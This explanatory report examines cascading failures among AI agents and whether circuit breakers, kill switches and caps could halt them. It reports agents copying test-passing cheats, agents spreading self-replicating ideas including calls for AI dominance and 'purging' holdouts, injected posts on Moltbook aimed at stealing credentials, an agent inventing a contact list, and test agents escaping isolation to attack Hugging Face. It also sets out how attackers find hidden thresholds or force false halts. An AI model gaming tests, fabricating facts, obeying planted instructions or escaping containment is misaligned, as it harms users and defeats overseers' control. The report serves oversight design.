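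Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, and no submission carried a label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings.

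On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network again contained a planted cheater. So whether cheating cascades depends on the task as well as on who can see whom. The gap between 44% and 2% is also partly due to where cheating happened to spread, which Vaid did not control. His smaller experiments are firmer evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because he controlled what each agent saw.

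These results suggest that such a cascade is hard to stop once it has spread. Switching off the first cheater would leave its code in the record, where other agents could still copy it. When a market falls too far, buyers can profit by pushing the price back up, but an honest agent in Vaid's teams gained nothing by resisting, and its correct code kept failing the test.

Starting again with fresh agents helped more. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

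### Ideas that tell agents to pass them on

The cheats spread because they were useful. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead studied ideas that spread by urging each agent to recruit others. They used an automated search to find persuasive versions of these ideas, gave one to a single agent, and let that agent message five others working on a coding project.

Harmless causes, such as saving whales, spread among agents running on every model tested. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some converted Gemini agents stopped working and discussed how to "purge" the agents that had not joined, although seriously harmful actions were rare. Spread was much weaker when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had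 to convince the rest.

The researchers also tested longer chains, in which agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. If an agent converts each agent it meets with probability p, the idea spreads to more and more agents when each meets more than 1/p others, or more than five at p = 0.2. The product of p and the number of meetings corresponds to k in the toy model of a cascade, with the same tipping point at 1.

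Unlike a fall in price, an idea can change as it spreads. After several meetings in one chain, a claim about American dominance had become advice about the stability of Linux computers. It was still spreading but no longer served its author's purpose. The search avoided this by finding versions that included an instruction to copy the text word for word. A filter could detect those more easily than a message that every agent rephrases.

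Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune to manipulation. They conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. The agent received the warning before its first contact with the manipulation, so the result fits Vaid's finding that early warnings work best.

A manipulated agent can also pass altered rules to other agents without any search for persuasive wording. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers planted instructions in an outside document that an agent used as its rulebook. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from a chat server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the altered rulebook with them, though nobody had told it to.

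### Moltbook

The largest public test of these dangers so far is Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents set up by people post, comment and vote. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that the site had more than 1.5 million agents by late February 2026.

10a Labs, a security firm, used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks. It classed 18% of them as harmful, but most of these were "manipulative", a category that 10a Labs warns may be too broad. The count of malicious posts, 3,378 or 1.5%, is more reliable because a security specialist also reviewed them. Some were written to look like system messages telling agents to upvote. Others were meant to make agents reveal passwords, install untrusted software, run commands on their owners' computers or send their traffic through a stranger's server. Many harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions about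 trading and automation, where an agent looking for advice would find them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites another count, by Riegler and Gautam, of 506 attempts in 72 hours to slip instructions to agents that read the site. One actor had posted 60 duplicates. The site also had a flaw that let anyone edit existing posts, so an attacker could make a post malicious after an agent had checked it.

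On 31 January, two Moltbook accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in one minute. About a quarter of the posts contained hidden instructions to upvote and follow. If 10a Labs' classifier counted all of them as harmful, the two accounts wrote about a sixth of the harmful posts in the sample. Moltbook introduced a test to verify agents a few days later, but people can get past it by hand or with a language model.

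Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, looked for coordination by finding bursts of activity in which several agents acted on the same post at nearly the same time. Almost all of these bursts lasted less than a day. Posts with a burst drew about six times as many early interactions as similar posts without one, and appeared more than three times as often in the feeds that the researchers sampled. The first figure partly results from the method, since posts were classed as coordinated because they had a burst of interactions. The second is more informative, but popular posts also attract bursts of genuine interest, and the researchers had no confirmed cases of manipulation to check against.

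The site also had the kind of hub that Abedini and colleagues found so dangerous. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), every agent fetched the same instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed it as a checklist. Anyone who controlled that file could have reached the whole network within half an hour without needing to persuade any of the agents.

Human prompting and repeated posting by a few agents explain much of what looked like agents influencing one another on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were directing. The posts that made the news, such as claims of consciousness and manifestos against humans, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of human prompting. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas that seemed to be spreading on the site mostly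 came from one agent, or a few, posting repeatedly.

Agents running by themselves rarely returned a comment, and 86% of first contacts between them happened through the feed of new posts. This makes agents less likely to persuade one another, but it also makes flooding the feed with new posts a good way to reach them.

None of these researchers could establish how many agents obeyed the malicious posts. 10a Labs measured only what agents were exposed to, and any damage would have happened on their owners' computers, which it could not observe. Investigators of the Flash Crash had account-level records, but no comparable records link a post that an agent read on Moltbook to what the agent did next.

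## What the market brakes would need in order to contain AI agents

A trading halt depends on several features of an exchange. All trading in a contract passes through one venue, or through a few that follow the same rule. Everyone accepts the price as the signal for a halt. The venue can identify the member that sent each order and refuse that member's next one. Somebody has the authority to stop and restart trading, and most trades can wait 15 minutes without much harm.

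The brakes worked badly when one of these conditions was missing. The five-second halt of 2010 covered the E-mini but not shares, which kept falling. In August 2015 the market-wide halt relied on an index that still included many of Friday's prices, and it never started. Knight had no clear rule about who should disconnect its router.

AI agents that trade shares use the same exchanges as everyone else, so they meet most of these conditions. Agents that swap messages, write code or buy things online may not meet any of them.

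### AI agents on an exchange

In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

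In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

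American legislators have also asked about herding. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI agents trading through registered brokers, according to Wang and Saxena. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

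None of this is a design yet, and it leaves open whether the brake should stop the whole market or only the AI agents. An ordinary trading halt stops AI agents along with everyone else, but a brake for agents alone would require identifying their orders. Brokers that offer accounts for AI agents know which accounts those are, so they could probably freeze new orders from them, the measure that did best in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

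The developer of a faulty model could also switch it off at every firm that uses it. That would be fast, but it would remove buyers as well as sellers. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of waiting orders. If many market makers depended on one model, switching it off in a crash could make the fall worse.

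### Brakes for agents that do other work

Hammond and colleagues recommend research on monitoring and stabilising groups of agents that adapt to one another, and on lessons from financial market regulation, but they do not specify a brake. They also point out that small changes in how agents are connected can dramatically change a group's behaviour, which makes it hard to choose a brake's threshold in advance.

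*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that agents deal with one another inside a controlled market, an "economic sandbox", with automatic circuit breakers. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate of particular agents. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

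The Australian government's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between agents run by one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. The available brakes get weaker in that order.

| Where the brake applies | What stops | On what signal | Who stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic sandbox | One agent, part of the market or all non-essential activity | A jump in transactions, one group hoarding resources or a burst of new tools | Automatic controls |
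| One organisation | One agent or a team of agents | Too many actions or tool calls, or too much spending | The organisation |
| Shared platform | Some activity or the whole platform | Total use passes a hidden limit, or many agents switch together | The platform's operator |
| Open internet | Nothing yet | None agreed | Nobody |

Like an exchange, the sandbox and the shared platform each have one venue and known members, so brakes should work reasonably well as long as the agents stay inside. The Australian report describes a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat channel and then answer messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. Pausing the original platform would not have closed that channel.

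The proposed signals also measure how much activity there is, not whether it is sound. A sudden jump in transactions might be a cascade or a popular sale. But the copied cheats in Vaid's experiments spread through ordinary code submissions, and a transaction count would have shown little.

Delays may be more useful outside financial markets, because a hotel booking or an order for office chairs can usually wait an hour, while a three-minute delay would make a stock exchange unworkable. The Australian report recommends a mandatory wait between an agent's decision and its effect, and a cooling-off period before purchases become final. A delay helps only if somebody is watching and can cancel the action, and it can't recover data that has already left a company.

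### The software circuit breaker

Programmers already use a "circuit breaker" to stop one failing service from making the programs that depend on it fail too. Suppose a shop's website sends 100 payment requests a second to an outside service. If the service stops responding and each request waits ten seconds before timing out, 1,000 requests will be waiting after ten seconds, and the website may also fail.

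A software circuit breaker sits between the two and counts failed requests. After, say, five failures in a row, it "opens", and new requests fail immediately, so customers see an error message or a backup option. After 30 seconds it lets one trial request through. Normal service resumes if that request succeeds. Otherwise, the breaker stays open for another 30 seconds.

This brake needs no regulator or agreement between companies, and it restarts automatically. But it can respond only to failures it can detect. A language model's wrong answers usually arrive promptly and in the right format, so the breaker counts them as successes.

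The Australian report describes an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty, suitably named file, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. An ordinary software breaker, which counts failed operations, would not have tripped, because creating and opening a file are successful operations.

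A breaker for agents would have to check the content of their output. Fixed rules can catch an impossible date or a price of −1. A second language model can look for subtler mistakes, but it may make the same ones. The Australian report cites a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and others, which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A breaker that tripped whenever two models disagreed would miss those cases.

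Checking against something outside the models works better where possible. Someone could have asked for the names of three of the 93 contacts and phoned them. For many tasks, though, nobody knows the right answer until later.

Another option is to use the workload of human reviewers as the signal. The Australian report suggests setting a maximum number of approvals per reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how quickly people approve them. If the load gets too high, the system slows or pauses low-priority agents. This stops agents from producing work faster than people can check it, though it does not detect errors. Breeden considers it unrealistic for a person to approve every action, so the organisation would still have to decide which ones need approval.

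### One company's kill switch

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is a kill switch inside one company, where most of the conditions that market brakes need are met. OpenAI runs the jobs, knows what they are and can decide who may stop them.

At Knight's average rate of loss, stopping within 35 seconds would have limited the firm's loss to about $6 million instead of more than $460 million. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, and an incident that summer showed how long it can take people to realize that an order is needed.

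According to Perez, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

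Four days is roughly 10,000 times as long as 35 seconds. Hugging Face could see the attack but had no way to switch off the agents. OpenAI controlled the agents but did not know they were responsible. A faster switch at OpenAI would have made little difference unless Hugging Face had known whom to call.

A kill switch also has to reach everything the agent has started. Some agents launch others to do part of a task, and these can keep running after someone stops the first one. The Australian report recommends passing the shutdown order down the chain, giving every agent an expiry time and limiting how many can run at once. The expiry times and the limit still help if the order doesn't reach every agent.

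### What a halt across companies would require

Developers have monitoring systems that call in a person when an agent crosses a threshold, according to an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Each system mostly covers one company's models. No framework requires or enables developers to test how their agents interact with those of other developers, so they would have little evidence for setting a joint threshold.

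A joint halt would also need to identify the agents. According to the Australian report, researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Banning one agent achieves little if its owner can keep using dozens of others. Websites had a similar identity problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. AI agents have no equivalent issuer, and it is hard to tell everyone on an open network that a certificate is no longer valid.

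Short-lived certificates could get around this. Each agent would need to keep renewing its permission to act, and a halt would mean refusing to renew it. To match OpenAI's 35 seconds, 1.5 million agents would need about 43,000 renewals a second. That may be technically manageable, but a fault at the issuer or an attack on it would stop every agent at once. The Australian report also warns that frequent reissuing is poorly suited to long-running agents.

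The largest gap is authority, because no operator can halt a failure alone once it spreads through several platforms. No standards body has brought the operators together, and an operator that halted all the platforms might be liable for the interruption. Emergency response teams already coordinate defences against ordinary cyberattacks, and that coordination could serve as a starting point.

Governments can order a stop, but the first major attempt cut off more users than it targeted. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the weakness was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against that particular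 method. According to Perez, the order was an export control and not part of any system for stopping AI.

Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments in the US, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when to restart. He proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent system, plus emergency power to order a stop in the infrastructure that agents run on. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence. Of the proposals, this comes closest to what a stock exchange has, but it would need several countries to adopt compatible rules.

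Authority alone is not enough either. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional in economic and informational cases, but mostly technical in cases involving agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

People may also fail to use a stop that works. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. An AI agent's failure will usually be much harder to recognise than an emergency like this one.

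### If an attacker learns the threshold

Someone who knows the threshold that triggers a brake can stay just below it. The Australian report therefore recommends hiding the limits on shared resources. Secrecy might also weaken any magnet effect.

An attacker can soon find a secret limit, however, if it stays fixed. If the limit is between 1 and 1,000 actions a minute, an attacker who tries 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range will find it in about ten attempts. Some of those attempts will trip the brake and warn the operator. Changing the limit at random makes the attacker start again, but also makes planning harder for honest users.

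Some limits work even when everyone knows them. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day, an attacker who knows this still cannot spend more with it. But an attacker with 88 agents could spend $44,000, so the cap has to apply to the owner rather than to each agent. That requires knowing who owns each agent.

### If the halt is the attack

A rival or an extortionist might want the agents to stop. In Wang and Saxena's market, selling about 500 shares might be enough to freeze 400 agents. On a shared platform, an attacker could flood the reviewers with requests until the system paused other people's work.

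People can also learn to ignore real alarms after too many false ones. In the earlier example based on Knight's losses, stopping was worthwhile with up to ten false alarms for every real one. If an attacker pushes the ratio above ten, ignoring every alarm becomes cheaper on average than stopping, and the attacker can then begin the real attack.

A milder first response can raise the limit of ten, which is the $10 million lost in a minute's delay divided by the $1 million cost of a needless stop. If slowing the agents prevents only half the loss but costs $100,000 when there is no fault, the limit rises to 50. This is a good argument for the graduated brakes in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Operators could also require a second, independent signal before a full halt, though they would lose time waiting for it.

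### Hospitals and power grids

When an exchange halts trading, everyone keeps what they own and waits. A hospital or an electricity network cannot stop as safely. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) warns that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-run power grid could cause a widespread blackout. Switching off all the grid's agents at once might also cause a blackout.

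Other dangerous machinery has the same problem. Perez notes that people can generally stop an escalator at once, but operators must shut down a chemical plant in sequence, and stopping one train on a railway affects others. The EU's AI Act requires that a stop button bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". Rules like this rarely define a safe state in enough detail, and the safe state differs from one task to the next. If a hospital's agents book operations and adjust patients' drips, a halt might block new bookings but keep each drip running at the last rate a nurse approved and call the nurse.

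The objection is therefore a good reason not to use one switch for everything, but not a reason to have none. A hospital that cannot stop a faulty agent safely is already in danger, because the agent may also stop by itself. The hospital needs a way to work without AI, and staff who remember how. The Australian report recommends reserving some decisions for people, partly to maintain those skills.

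Exempting essential services from a general pause, as *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes, would avoid the worst harm. Someone would have to draw up the list of exemptions before an emergency and check each entry, since an attacker would want an agent that nobody was allowed to stop.

### What each brake needs

| Brake | One venue | A trusted signal | Known participants | Authority to stop and restart | Actions that can wait or be undone |
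|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Yes, or venues that act together | Yes, the price | No, it stops everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Freeze on AI traders | No, if every broker applies it | Yes, the price | Yes, to separate agents from people | Yes | Yes |
| One company's kill switch | Yes, systems the company controls | No, someone's judgement is enough | Yes, including agents that other agents started | Yes | Yes, or a safe state |
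| Halt across companies | No, if the operators agree to act together | Yes, one that all of them accept | Yes | Yes, and it does not exist yet | Yes, or a safe state |
| Software circuit breaker | No | Yes, errors that look like errors | No | No, it is automatic | Yes, or a backup service |
| Cap on spending or actions | No | No, only an accurate count | Yes, or one owner can use many agents | Yes, to set and change the cap | Yes |
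| Delay before an action takes effect | Yes, or a delay at every venue | Yes, to know what to cancel | No | Yes, to cancel in time | Yes, they must be able to wait |
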